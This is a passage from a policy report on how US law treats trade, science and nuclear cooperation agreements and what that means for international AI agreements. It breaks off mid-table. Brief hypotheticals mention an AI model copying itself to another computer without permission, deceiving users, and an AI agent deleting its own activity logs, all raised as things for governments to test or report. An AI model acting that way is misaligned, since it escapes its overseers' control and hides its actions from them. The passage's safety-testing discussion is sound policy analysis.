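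The critical minerals agreement that the United States and Japan signed in March 2023 shows that a trade label can have legal effects of its own. The agreement cut no tariffs, and many of its provisions only confirmed existing obligations or required the two governments to consult each other. But a 2022 law offered tax credits for electric vehicles if enough of the minerals in their batteries came from the United States or from a country with which it had a "free trade agreement", a term Congress had not defined. The Treasury decided that the minerals agreement counted, so minerals from Japan qualified.

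The label mattered here because the statute didn't define "free trade agreement", which left an agency to interpret the term. Some members of Congress protested that a free trade agreement had to eliminate tariffs on substantially all trade. Congress later ended the tax credits for vehicles bought after September 2025, so the dispute now has little practical importance. But a law that gave privileges to countries with an "AI safety agreement" without defining the term could cause a similar dispute.

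In 2025 the second Trump administration raised tariffs on most imports and then offered to lower them for countries that made concessions. Its deal with the United Kingdom, announced in May, allowed 100,000 British cars a year into the United States at a 10 percent tariff. A deal with the European Union in July capped tariffs on most European goods at 15 percent. Both deals contained detailed numbers but were non-binding, which makes them easier to defend as ordinary diplomacy.

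In 1974, a federal appeals court accepted a similar defence in *Consumers Union v. Kissinger*, upholding arrangements in which foreign steelmakers promised the executive branch that they would limit their exports to the United States. The majority reasoned that the promises were voluntary and unenforceable. A dissenting judge objected that trade agreements between governments also depend largely on good faith.

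The administration later signed agreements on reciprocal trade, written as binding, with Malaysia and Cambodia in October 2025 and with countries including Argentina and Indonesia in early 2026. It did not ask Congress to approve them before signing. The objections to the Japanese and Indo-Pacific agreements apply more strongly to these, because tariffs are central to Congress's own powers.

### How Congress has responded

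Members of the Finance Committee warned President Joe Biden in December 2022 that making broad trade agreements on presidential authority alone would interfere with Congress's powers. Their clearest success came the next year, when Congress passed a law approving an agreement with Taiwan that the administration had not submitted for approval. The agreement, signed in June 2023, covers customs procedures, regulation and corruption.

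Because Congress approved the agreement with Taiwan by law, it could attach conditions. The law states that the president "lacks the authority to enter into binding trade agreements absent approval from Congress". Any further agreement under the same trade initiative needs its own act of Congress, and the administration must show its proposed texts to congressional committees before it shares them with Taiwan. The law also specifies that the agreement is not a free trade agreement for the purposes of the electric vehicle credit, so the Treasury could not treat it as one, as it had done with Japan's agreement.

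Biden signed the law but said he would disregard some of its negotiating rules where they infringed his constitutional powers. He did not object to the requirement that Congress approve later agreements. That requirement covers only agreements under the named initiative, so a president could negotiate with Taiwan under another heading and argue that it did not apply. The general declaration has no such limit, but it contains no penalty, and the later reciprocal trade agreements suggest that it has not restrained the executive branch much.

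Wyden introduced a stronger bill in July 2026. The *Congressional Trade Powers Reform Act of 2026* would require Congress to approve all binding trade agreements and most new tariffs, and would move the Trade Representative's office out of the Executive Office of the President (Wyden, 2026). Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, which improves the bill's chances of getting a hearing. But a president is unlikely to sign a bill that gives up this much power, and overriding a veto would take two thirds of each house.

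If the bill became law, the trade label would hinder officials who wanted to make an AI agreement quickly. A binding promise to exchange incident reports might need a vote if it were a trade agreement, but not if it were a confidence-building measure or a scientific arrangement. The administration would then have a strong incentive to describe it as one of the latter two.

### Tariff threats after *Learning Resources*

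Many of the 2025 deals depended on tariffs that the president had no power to impose. The administration imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president regulate imports and other transactions during a declared emergency. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that this law does not authorise tariffs. The court was interpreting the statute, so Congress could still grant that power in clearer words.

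The decision removed the president's most flexible threat. Under the administration's reading of the law, a president could declare an emergency and impose a tariff of any size on any country, without an investigation. The powers that remained are considerable but come with conditions:

- **Section 232** allows tariffs if the Commerce Department finds that imports of a product threaten national security. It also refers to negotiating agreements that limit those imports.
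- **Section 301** allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices that burden American commerce. By September 2026 the administration was using it to tax most imports.
- **Section 338**, from 1930, allows tariffs of up to 50 percent against countries that discriminate against American commerce. The administration used it for the first time in August, against Canada.
- **Section 122** allows tariffs of up to 15 percent to deal with balance-of-payments problems, but only for 150 days unless Congress extends them.

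If another country forced American AI companies to reveal their code, the president could plausibly call that an unfair practice and threaten tariffs under section 301. That argument would be much harder to make if the country only refused to limit its own AI training, because its AI industry might become a dangerous competitor without discriminating against American commerce. Tariffs under section 232 would require a finding about imports of particular products, such as chips or robots, rather than about what happens in a foreign data centre.

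The president therefore has more leverage to open AI markets than to restrict AI development. The emergency law still permits sanctions and bans on transactions, since the court ruled only on tariffs. A government that wanted to punish countries for staying out of an agreement to limit AI training, as Scher and colleagues propose, would do better to use sanctions and transaction bans, which belong more naturally to security policy than to trade.

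### Whether trade agreements must be treaties

Opponents of NAFTA argued that the agreement was invalid because the Senate had never approved it as a treaty. The Senate passed the bill implementing it in 1993 by 61 votes to 38, which was enough for ordinary legislation but five votes short of two thirds of the senators voting. In *Made in the USA Foundation v. United States*, a district court upheld the agreement, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2001 because it raised a political question.

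Like NAFTA, the agreements with Central America and the Dominican Republic (55 to 45) and with Oman (62 to 32) would have failed as treaties, judging by the final Senate votes. Some senators might have voted differently on a treaty, but the choice of legal form probably decided whether at least one or two of these agreements took effect. Avoiding the treaty process also has a drawback, because the House can then block an agreement, and it passed the Central American one by only two votes.

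The 2001 decision makes it unlikely that a court would strike down an AI trade agreement merely because Congress approved it by majority vote. The decision is less helpful for other kinds of AI agreement, such as a halt on AI training, even if they are called trade agreements. The appeals court was discussing commercial agreements such as NAFTA, and much of the case for approving trade agreements by legislation rests on Congress's express powers over tariffs and foreign commerce.

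The decision also does not protect agreements that Congress has not approved. In 1953 another appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement restricting imports of Canadian potatoes, because the president had ignored a procedure Congress had set for such restrictions. It added that power over foreign commerce belongs to Congress, not the president. The Supreme Court upheld the result on other grounds. A court could likewise refuse to enforce an AI agreement that conflicted with the export control laws.

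### Which AI commitments fit a trade agreement

Market access fits best in a trade agreement. Governments can promise not to discriminate against each other's AI services, not to tax them at the border and not to demand source code as a condition of sale. Digital trade agreements already contain such promises, and the United States made some of them in its agreement with Japan without changing its laws.

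Chip supply fits reasonably well in a trade agreement. Two governments could agree to warn each other of shortages, lower tariffs on chipmaking equipment or avoid sudden export bans. The Commerce Department could carry out some of these promises under its existing power to license exports. But if the AI OVERWATCH bill in Congress becomes law, the president could not promise China the most advanced chips while the bill's ban lasted, whatever the agreement was called.

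Trade negotiators also have experience with testing standards. Countries often agree to accept each other's product tests so that companies do not have to repeat them. A similar AI agreement could let a developer test a model for dangerous abilities in one country and use the results in another. This would save companies money and might encourage governments to adopt better tests, but they might instead settle on the weakest test that everyone could accept. The agreement would also do little for safety if neither country required testing.

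A halt on training fits poorly under the 2015 trade law, which was for agreements that reduced barriers to trade and made progress toward the law's commercial objectives. A ban on developing a product does neither. The law also generally excluded agreements with countries that failed to meet minimum standards against human trafficking and were not making significant efforts to do so. The State Department has put China in that category for years, so even an ordinary trade agreement with China would have had difficulty qualifying.

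Congress could solve these problems by writing a fast-track law specifically for AI. The law could set safety objectives, allow an agreement with China and guarantee a vote without amendments. The proposal for critical minerals shows that members are willing to consider a special procedure for one sector. But Congress would have to pass the AI law first, and members who opposed a halt would have strong reason to fight it then. The advantage would come from the procedure, which Congress could just as easily use for a security agreement.

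Enforcement would still be a problem. When a country breaks a trade agreement, the usual remedy is to let the injured country withdraw benefits of similar value, often by raising tariffs, until the violation stops. This works fairly well for dairy quotas, because the damage is mostly financial and the offender can reverse course. A country that secretly trained a prohibited model would still have it after paying the tariffs, and might consider it well worth the cost.

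## Science and technology agreements with China and with allies

Science agreements usually require less from Congress than trade agreements do. Most of them cut no tariffs, limit no weapons and change no domestic law, so presidents conclude them without a vote. The United States has about 60, with more than 2,000 sub-agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). The agreement with China attracted little attention in Washington for most of its history, but House Republicans began attacking it as a security risk in 2023.

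### What the 1979 agreement required

President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China Science and Technology Agreement on January 31, 1979, weeks after their governments established diplomatic relations. It took effect on signature and never went to the Senate. Its term was five years, which the two governments could extend by mutual consent.

The original text, in the USC US-China Institute's *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange, Jan. 31, 1979*, imposes few firm duties. Cooperation "may include" exchanges of scientists, shared information, and joint research and testing, but it depends on available funds and each country's laws. The governments promised only their "best efforts" to let in each other's researchers and equipment and to give the researchers access to places, institutions and data.

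Most of the work took place under narrower arrangements between agencies. The Congressional Research Service estimates that there were about 30 protocols and 40 sub-agreements, on subjects including farming, nuclear safety, and standards and measurement. Under the 1979 text, these arrangements can continue after the main agreement ends. The main agreement still helped by giving agencies common terms. The State Department argued in 2023 that without it, each agency would have had to negotiate separately with Beijing (TechNode's *US is seeking a six-month extension to tech agreement with China* (2023)).

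The main statute on science agreements is section 2656d of title 22, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of President*. It gives the Secretary of State "primary responsibility for coordination and oversight" of major science and technology agreements. The Secretary must consider factors including their scientific merit, possible commercial links and national security concerns. Before negotiations begin, the agencies responsible for security, trade and technology policy must have a chance to review the proposed agreement. Officials therefore can't avoid a security review by calling a major agreement scientific.

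The section does not expressly allow the Secretary to conclude agreements. The law on the US Trade Representative has a similar gap, which has caused serious disputes with Congress. The gap has mattered less for science agreements, probably because they typically commit agencies only to use money and powers they already have. An AI agreement that committed them to more would need a better legal basis.

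### How the agreement became a security question

From the start, the agreement served Washington's aim of building closer ties with China to counter the Soviet Union. Congress worried about its military effects long before 2023. The defence act for fiscal 2003 required the State, Defense and Commerce departments and the CIA to report every two years on how the agreement benefited China's economy and armed forces. Congress repealed that requirement in 2016. The first Trump administration renewed the agreement in 2018, after adding stronger terms on intellectual property. Hong Kong Free Press' *US seeks to extend China science accord, but only briefly for now* (2023) describes the renewals up to then as passing "without drama".

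The agreement had helped China catch up when it was a poor country, but by then China was a much stronger competitor. In 1991 it ranked seventh in research spending among the countries that reported figures to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. By 2021 it ranked second, behind the United States.

In June 2023, Mike Gallagher, the chair of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and nine other Republicans urged Secretary of State Antony Blinken to let the agreement expire that August. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Stefanik (2023), they gave two main examples. In 2018 the American weather agency had organised a project with its Chinese counterpart to study the atmosphere with instrumented balloons, and a few years later China flew a similar balloon over American military sites. The Department of Agriculture was also working with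 Chinese institutions on ways to analyse satellite and drone images for irrigation.

The balloon example is weak because the letter doesn't show that China used anything it learned from the weather project for surveillance. The irrigation example is somewhat better because methods for analysing images of fields can also help analyse images of military bases. The letter's most serious argument is that, under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove barriers between civilian research and the armed forces, American officials could not be confident that any useful result would stay in civilian use.

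The State Department responded by extending the agreement for six months while it sought better terms. The Pentagon took part in the government's review, according to DefenseScoop's *Urged by House Republicans, the Pentagon and other agencies are assessing whether* (2023). The State Department extended the agreement for another six months in February 2024, this time without a White House announcement, according to Patrick and Han's *Bill to put US-China science pact under new scrutiny passes House committee*. The agreement lapsed on August 27, 2024.

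Gallagher's select committee could investigate and make recommendations, but the bill to give Congress more oversight went through the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Andy Barr, a Republican, led the bill with Dina Titus, a Democrat, and the committee approved it 50 to 0. The full House passed it on September 9, 2024, without a recorded vote. It would have required the State Department to send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Foreign Relations committees the text of any science agreement with China, along with an assessment of its risks, at least 15 days before the agreement took effect. The department would also have had to report every year on projects under the agreement.

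Members supported the bill for very different reasons. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Science and Technology Agreement Enhanced Congressional Notification Act of 2024* (2024), Barr called the cooperation that began in 1979 "a massive, massive mistake". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said it had helped prevent disease and reduce pollution, and wanted oversight so that it could continue safely. The unanimous committee vote is therefore good evidence that both parties wanted to know about science agreements with China, but weak evidence of whether they wanted such agreements.

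A harsher Senate version would have revoked the existing agreement unless the State Department notified Congress about it within 60 days of enactment, according to The Lobby News' *Science and Technology Agreement Enhanced Congressional Notification Act of 2023* (2023). The Senate referred both bills to its Foreign Relations Committee, and neither became law.

A law like Barr's would matter for AI because its definition of a science agreement covered memorandums of understanding as well as treaties, if their purpose was joint research or sharing technical knowledge. A non-binding plan to test AI models with China would have needed 15 days' notice. An exchange of incident reports would probably have needed it too if officials described it as pooling technical knowledge, but they could have argued that a crisis hotline had a different purpose. Calling an agreement scientific would then have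 brought more scrutiny from Congress than calling it a security agreement.

### The narrowed agreement of December 2024

On December 12, 2024, fourteen Republicans, including John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor as chair of the select committee, asked Blinken to stop the renewal. They argued that it would "tie the hands" of the incoming Trump administration. The two governments signed a five-year extension the next day.

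The State Department answered its critics mainly by narrowing the agreement. It now covers only basic research between the two governments, such as work on earthquake data, and the department said it "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies" (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. and China renew science and tech pact* (2024)). The department must weigh the risks and benefits of any cooperation that other agencies propose. The agreement also includes a procedure for settling disputes and allows termination if that procedure fails (Martina and Brunnstrom's *Biden administration inks renewed science cooperation deal with China* (2024)).

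The United States obtained new terms on data and on the safety of its researchers, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*. An annex provides for transparency and reciprocity in sharing government data. Under another clause, neither government "should arbitrarily detain, harass, abuse, or coercively threaten" people because of their work under the agreement. "Should" is weaker than a clear prohibition, but the 1979 text had nothing comparable.

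China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) criticises the new text for excluding private companies and researchers, who are often more exposed to political pressure than officials. It also points out that the English text makes cooperation subject to each country's laws and "regulations", while the Chinese text uses a word for a lower-ranking kind of rule. A Chinese ministry might therefore be able to weaken the terms on intellectual property without changing a law. An AI agreement that used a technical term such as "incident" or "frontier model" could have the same problem if the two language versions defined it differently.

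The narrowed agreement is poorly suited to AI cooperation. The US government includes AI on its list of critical and emerging technologies, so a joint project to build better models would clearly conflict with the State Department's description of the agreement. It is less clear whether safety testing would conflict, because measuring a model is different from developing it. But better tests can help developers find and fix a model's weaknesses, and most of the models worth testing belong to companies outside the agreement's scope.

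The agreement's five-year term runs until 2029, but there is little sign that it supports much new work. CSIS described cooperation between the two governments as "highly constrained" even after the renewal. In 2025 the State Department eliminated the office that negotiated and oversaw science agreements, losing about 17 civilian officials, FedScoop reported. In July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other Chinese institutions to a list of foreign institutions it considers a research security risk. China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026) reports that the list now has 130 entries, 88 of them Chinese.

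When the two presidents met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both but doesn't mention the science agreement. The governments apparently saw no need to use that agreement, though it might once have covered this kind of information exchange.

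In May 2026 Moolenaar introduced a bill to prohibit certain federally funded research with foreign entities, and all six of its cosponsors were Republicans (AIP's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act of 2026* (2026)). Its sponsors presented it as a defence against the Chinese Communist Party, but the House referred it to the Science Committee (wtfvote.us' *To prohibit certain federally funded research collaborations with certain foreign entities* (2026)). The bill regulates research grants, so the referral is further evidence that bills go to committees according to what the bills do.

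### Technology deals with allies

While research ties with China shrank, the Trump administration signed new technology agreements with allies. It called three of them Technology Prosperity Deals and presented them as a way to speed up innovation and investment. A fourth text, the Pax Silica declaration, concerned the AI supply chain.

| Agreement | Main promises on AI | Binding? | Connection to trade talks |
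|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, September 2025 | Cooperation between the two governments' AI institutes, joint research and policies that favour innovation | No | Washington suspended it in December 2025 while seeking trade concessions |
| Japan, October 2025 | Cooperation on measurement and standards, and promotion of AI exports | No | Signed during a presidential visit that also dealt with trade and investment |
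| South Korea, October 2025 | Similar cooperation, plus fewer burdens on technology companies, including rules on where they host data | No | Signed during a visit that also produced a deal on tariffs and investment |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | Secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and AI models | No | Linked to economic security more than to any one trade deal |

The British deal has the most useful terms for AI safety. It strengthens an existing partnership between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, two government bodies that test advanced models. The two are to share methods for measuring AI models and developing standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025).

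The rest is much vaguer. The two governments promise to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" (Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption*). The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* calls them "Participants", a common way to avoid the language of a binding agreement. They did agree to form a ministerial working group within six months and review progress every year (The European's *UK and U.S unveil landmark tech pact with £250bn investment surge*). But the memorandum commits neither government to specific changes in law or trade rules, or to particular funding of its own (Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, 2025).

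Lentini and Adam (2025) point out in *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal* that the British technology deal came about four months after the two countries' trade deal. The memorandum tied its start to progress on that trade deal. In December 2025 the United States suspended the technology deal because it wanted faster British concessions on trade barriers such as food standards. Neither government had accused the other of failing to cooperate on AI. The two countries' AI institutes had worked together before the deal and could in principle continue, but the suspension put new joint projects in doubt.

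Japan and South Korea negotiated their deals alongside larger talks on tariffs and investment, so Washington could use the same tactic against them. Signing a technology agreement as part of a trade package carries this risk even when the agreement itself contains no trade concessions. A government that wanted to protect safety testing from tariff disputes could put it in a separate memorandum between the two institutes, with no trade conditions.

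Pax Silica is a broader statement of economic security policy. The first partners to join the United States included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. The members said they would cooperate on the materials and technology needed for AI and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration doesn't set a safety standard or limit AI training. India joined within weeks of announcing a framework for a trade deal with the United States, though the timing alone doesn't show that either depended on the other.

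The State Department can also present such cooperation as industrial policy, civil nuclear energy or supply chain security, and one deal may cover several of these. The British deal covered nuclear energy and quantum computing as well as AI. Its AI promises were not binding, and officials did not need a vote in Congress to make them, although they may have to report a significant non-binding instrument afterwards.

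### What cooperation can achieve without a new law

A science framing suits work that government laboratories can do themselves. Suppose American and British officials want to know whether a model can copy itself onto another computer without permission. Their institutes could agree on the task, the tools the model may use and what counts as success. Each could then run the test on the models it can access, and the two could compare results. If the results differed, researchers could check whether the models behaved differently or whether one team had given its model better instructions.

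The institutes could do all of this without a common law on AI. They could also exchange safety research, lend each other staff and publish a shared standard for reporting test results, which companies might then adopt voluntarily. This would be modest progress, but governments will find it very hard to agree on a limit for a dangerous ability if they can't agree on how to measure it.

Cooperation would be harder with China than with allies, but still possible. American officials could share a general method for testing whether a model deceives its users without giving China the model or the exact test questions. Each government could test its own country's models and report a summary. Neither would have strong proof that the other had reported honestly, so the reports would be more useful for building understanding than for verifying compliance.

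Existing science law gives officials very little power over private companies. Section 2656d sets out how the Secretary of State coordinates agreements, but it doesn't let anyone order a company to hand over a model, report an incident or stop a training run. The 1979 agreement with China could not provide those powers either, because it made cooperation subject to each country's existing laws. A cap on training runs would therefore need an act of Congress, whether the agreement was called scientific or something else. The scientific label is most useful when governments only want to learn something together.

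### The Senate fight and the transfer of know-how

Supporters of a science framing can point out that the agreement with China has lasted more than 45 years, apart from a lapse of less than four months in 2024, without needing a Senate vote. State Department officials said that cooperation continued during the lapse. A treaty on research with China probably could not have won two thirds of the Senate in December 2024.

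The agreement avoided a vote but still met political opposition, because it had to be renewed about every five years and each renewal gave opponents a chance to attack it. Ten House members drew attention to it with a letter, and the administration then spent more than a year negotiating a version that critics might tolerate. Deborah Seligsohn, a political scientist at Villanova University who supports the agreement, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the new safeguards seemed partly meant to make it "palatable" to the next administration. The safeguards may have helped the agreement survive, but they also excluded most of the technology that matters for AI.

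Some evidence supports the objection about know-how. In 2017 American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents that were tied to projects under the agreement and that China had commercialised without commercial benefit to the United States. American companies also complained that a joint clean energy centre, set up in 2009, ignored the risks of sharing valuable technology and helped Chinese competitors in fields such as electric vehicles. The patent count doesn't show how much China would have invented anyway, but it suggests that joint work on commercial products is risky.

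Cooperation on public health has a better record. CSIS credits it with a study that helped prevent millions of birth defects and with flu surveillance that improved the seasonal vaccine. CSIS also argues that the United States now has more to learn from China than it did in 1979, and that cutting research ties has made American scientists less productive. These benefits are a good reason to keep some cooperation, though they don't show that sharing AI research would be equally safe.

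The risk depends heavily on what the two sides share. A warning that a certain kind of AI agent has started deleting its own activity logs would help China prevent accidents but do little to make its models more capable. A detailed method for getting a model to complete difficult biological tasks could be dangerous, even if American researchers developed it only to test for weapons risks. Safety research can fall between these two, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

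Officials could reduce the danger by sharing incident reports and general testing methods first, and withholding model weights, training techniques and the most sensitive test questions. They could also require a security review before each new kind of exchange. These limits would exclude some valuable research, but an agreement that included them would be much easier to defend in Congress than a broad promise to cooperate on AI.

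China could still withhold information under a science agreement. It reportedly withheld influenza strains that American vaccine makers needed, and in 2019 it cut off access to American-funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. An AI incident could be just as embarrassing to the government responsible. A science agreement might produce years of useful exchanges about minor incidents and then fail when one side most needed to know about a serious one.

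## Nuclear cooperation agreements and the Saudi case

Presidents can sign most science agreements without asking Congress, but civilian nuclear technology has separate rules. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 bars significant nuclear trade with another country until the United States has concluded a framework agreement with it. Significant trade includes reactors, their critical parts and reactor fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026). The other country gets access to American technology and promises in return not to use it for weapons.

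These "123 agreements" therefore serve both trade and security. Companies want them for the contracts they make possible, but the president must find that each one will promote the country's defence and not create "an unreasonable risk" to it.

### Nine conditions and a 90-day review

The law sets nine conditions for an agreement, which the Arms Control Association (2026), a critic of the Saudi deal, summarises in a guide to it:

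1. Safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting, must cover the transferred material and equipment permanently.
2. A country without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all its nuclear material, whoever supplied it.
3. The country may not use the transfers for weapons or, in most cases, any other military purpose.
4. The United States may demand the transfers back if a country without nuclear weapons tests a nuclear device or violates its IAEA safeguards agreement.
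5. The country needs American consent to pass the transfers on to anyone else.
6. It must protect the material physically.
7. It needs American consent to enrich the uranium or reprocess the spent fuel, since both processes can produce material for bombs.
8. It needs American approval for any plutonium or highly enriched uranium that results from the agreement.
9. The same conditions apply to material and facilities that the country produces with what it received.

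Negotiations take 400 days on average, according to the National Academies, and can take a decade or more with a new partner. The president then sends Congress the text and a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, which explains how the agreement meets the nine conditions. The Senate Foreign Relations and House Foreign Affairs committees have 30 days to consult with the administration, and Congress then has another 60 days to act. The count excludes any recess of more than three days by either house, and a final adjournment of Congress interrupts it (Congressional Research Service, 2008).

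The consultation can be a formality. When President George W. Bush submitted an agreement with Russia in 2008, he already stated his approval in his first letter. Trump approved the Saudi agreement on July 16, 2026, more than a month before Congress received it.

If Congress does nothing, the agreement takes effect. To block it, both houses must pass a joint resolution of disapproval. The resolution gets expedited consideration and needs only a simple majority, but the president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. Originally, the two houses could block an agreement with a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overrule the executive branch this way, and in 1985 Congress substituted the joint resolution. If all 100 senators vote, the president needs only 34 of them to sustain a veto and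 save a 123 agreement, compared with the 67 needed to approve a treaty.

The president can also exempt an agreement from one or more of the nine conditions by finding that insisting on them would seriously harm American non-proliferation goals or endanger the common defence. An exempt agreement takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it, so either house can block it by voting against it or not acting. No exempt agreement is in force. Congress passed a special law in 2006 to make cooperation possible with India, which has nuclear weapons and does not put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards.

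The nine conditions do not include the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets IAEA inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work. Congress dealt with it separately in the defence act for fiscal 2020. If the other country has no Additional Protocol, the president can't submit the assessment statement until 90 days after giving Congress a report on why the deal serves national security and would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. Trump was the first president to use this waiver, according to Just Security's *How Congress Should Judge a Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*. If the Additional Protocol had been a tenth condition, he would have needed a vote in both houses rather than a report and a 90-day wait.

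### The Saudi agreement

The United States and Saudi Arabia began discussing nuclear cooperation in 2009, but the talks kept stalling because Saudi Arabia refused to give up enrichment or accept the Additional Protocol. Its leaders have said publicly that they would seek a nuclear weapon if Iran got one.

During Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington in November 2025, the two governments declared that they had completed negotiations on nuclear cooperation. They said American companies would be the kingdom's "partners of choice" but did not publish the agreement's text. Jim Risch, the Republican chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said any agreement had to include the "gold standard". The term comes from the 2009 US agreement in which the United Arab Emirates permanently gave up enrichment and reprocessing.

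The agreement that ministers signed in July 2026 does not meet that standard. It would last 30 years and could allow enrichment in stages. The two governments will first spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes sense. If they then agree in writing, the kingdom could enrich uranium covered by the agreement to 5 percent, the level most reactors use. A second study could raise the limit to 20 percent. Weapons usually need about 90 percent, but enriching to 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach that level.

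News reports describe a plan for a "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run so that Saudi staff would have no direct access to the centrifuges. The details may be in two confidential letters that accompany the agreement. The United States has never before transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons.

A separate safeguards agreement replaces the Additional Protocol. IAEA inspectors could visit "covered sites", where the two countries work together, with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already there. These terms are stricter than Saudi Arabia's existing safeguards. But the inspectors would have no clear right to enter undeclared sites elsewhere in the country, which is where covert programmes are usually built. The IAEA's board must approve the agreement before any nuclear cooperation begins.

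The administration sent the agreement to Congress on August 24 and treated it as non-exempt, so Congress did not need to vote to approve it. House Democrats introduced a resolution of disapproval in September, and Democratic Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced another in October. In late November, the Arms Control Association complained that Congress had not held a public hearing.

The Senate was due to vote on December 8 on whether to take up the resolution, and the agreement was due to take effect on December 14, according to WGAU's *Senate vote will test support for Trump's nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026). Some Republicans were sceptical of the deal, but the Republican House might not have taken up the resolution, and Trump would almost certainly have vetoed it. The Congressional Research Service (2008) pointed out during the review of the Russian agreement that Congress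 may have to pass a resolution with more than ten days of the review period left, because a president has ten days to act on it. Only six days remained on December 8, so Trump could have waited for the agreement to take effect without vetoing the resolution.

Before the agreement takes effect, the two governments must exchange diplomatic notes. Trump has also insisted that Saudi Arabia join the Abraham Accords, under which several countries recognised Israel, although the agreement's text doesn't mention them. Once the agreement is in force, the new Democratic Congress could still make it hard to carry out, as AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) argues. Congress could attach conditions to export licences, as it did with the 1985 nuclear agreement with China. Those conditions held up American nuclear exports until President Clinton certified in 1998 that China met them.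 A law imposing new conditions on Saudi Arabia would face a veto, but Congress could put the conditions in a spending or defence bill that Trump would be reluctant to reject.

### Commerce against proliferation

The administration mostly presented the agreement as a commercial deal. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) announced a "decades-long, multi-billion-dollar partnership", and Risch, who was by then defending the deal, promised investment and jobs. Critics focused on nuclear weapons, with Markey saying the deal was "about megatons and not megawatts" (Zengerle, 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*). Representative Brad Sherman, a Democrat, objected to helping proliferation "just because U.S. companies stand to make a profit" (WNYC's *Trump administration signs commercial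 nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*).

None of this affected the procedure. The agreement went to the same committees, with the same deadlines, as it would have if the White House had called it a non-proliferation pact. Commercial benefit is not one of the legal criteria. The waiver also required the administration to make a security case in writing, whatever it said in public. In its report to Congress, described in the Arms Control Association's *Is Trump Jeopardizing Nonproliferation Efforts to Get A Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026), the administration argued that cooperation would keep out strategic competitors and make power supplies more reliable in a country that hosts American bases.

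The commercial framing may have helped politically, but the evidence is thin. Risch went from demanding the gold standard to defending a deal without it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had moved even further, since as a senator he had written a bill with Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol and give up enrichment. Risch and Rubio both had strong reasons to support a president of their own party, so the talk of jobs may have mattered much less than who negotiated the deal.

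Critics could also attack the commercial case. Under the agreement, Saudi Arabia is to use "qualified suppliers", but the two governments can add foreign companies to the list. American reactors would probably cost more and take longer to build than Russian or South Korean ones. The Bush administration made similar promises about India, and no American company has sold a reactor there since that deal became final in 2008. A president who presented an AI agreement as a source of export contracts would invite similar scrutiny.

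### Proposals to copy the model for computing power

Advanced AI chips and nuclear reactors are both expensive and hard to make, a few countries control their supply, and buyers can use them for both peaceful and dangerous purposes. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, built on these similarities in a 2024 proposal called "Chips for Peace". The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision.

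Under O'Keefe's proposal, the United States and its allies would commit to regulating the most advanced AI development at home, sharing the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and using tools such as export controls on chips to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. The United States would take on more than it does under section 123. In a 123 agreement the buyer makes nearly all the non-proliferation promises, whereas O'Keefe's members would have to restrain their own companies too. The United States would probably need a separate act of Congress to do that.

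The government came closest to such a system in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule that capped chip exports to most countries and offered higher caps to governments that signed security arrangements with Washington. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and turned to individual deals.

The crown prince's visit in November 2025 shows how differently American law treats the two technologies. That week the Commerce Department said it would let Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. It could do this under its ordinary licensing powers, without submitting an agreement to Congress. The nuclear deal from the same visit needed an assessment statement, a waiver report and a 90-day review before anyone could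 ship a reactor part. (The AI OVERWATCH bill would not close this gap, because it does not offer access in exchange for promises.)

### What an AI version of section 123 would need

No statute requires a country to sign a cooperation agreement before it can import American AI chips. Congress could write such a statute by adapting the conditions for nuclear cooperation agreements, though some would adapt much better than others.

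| Nuclear condition | Possible AI condition | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
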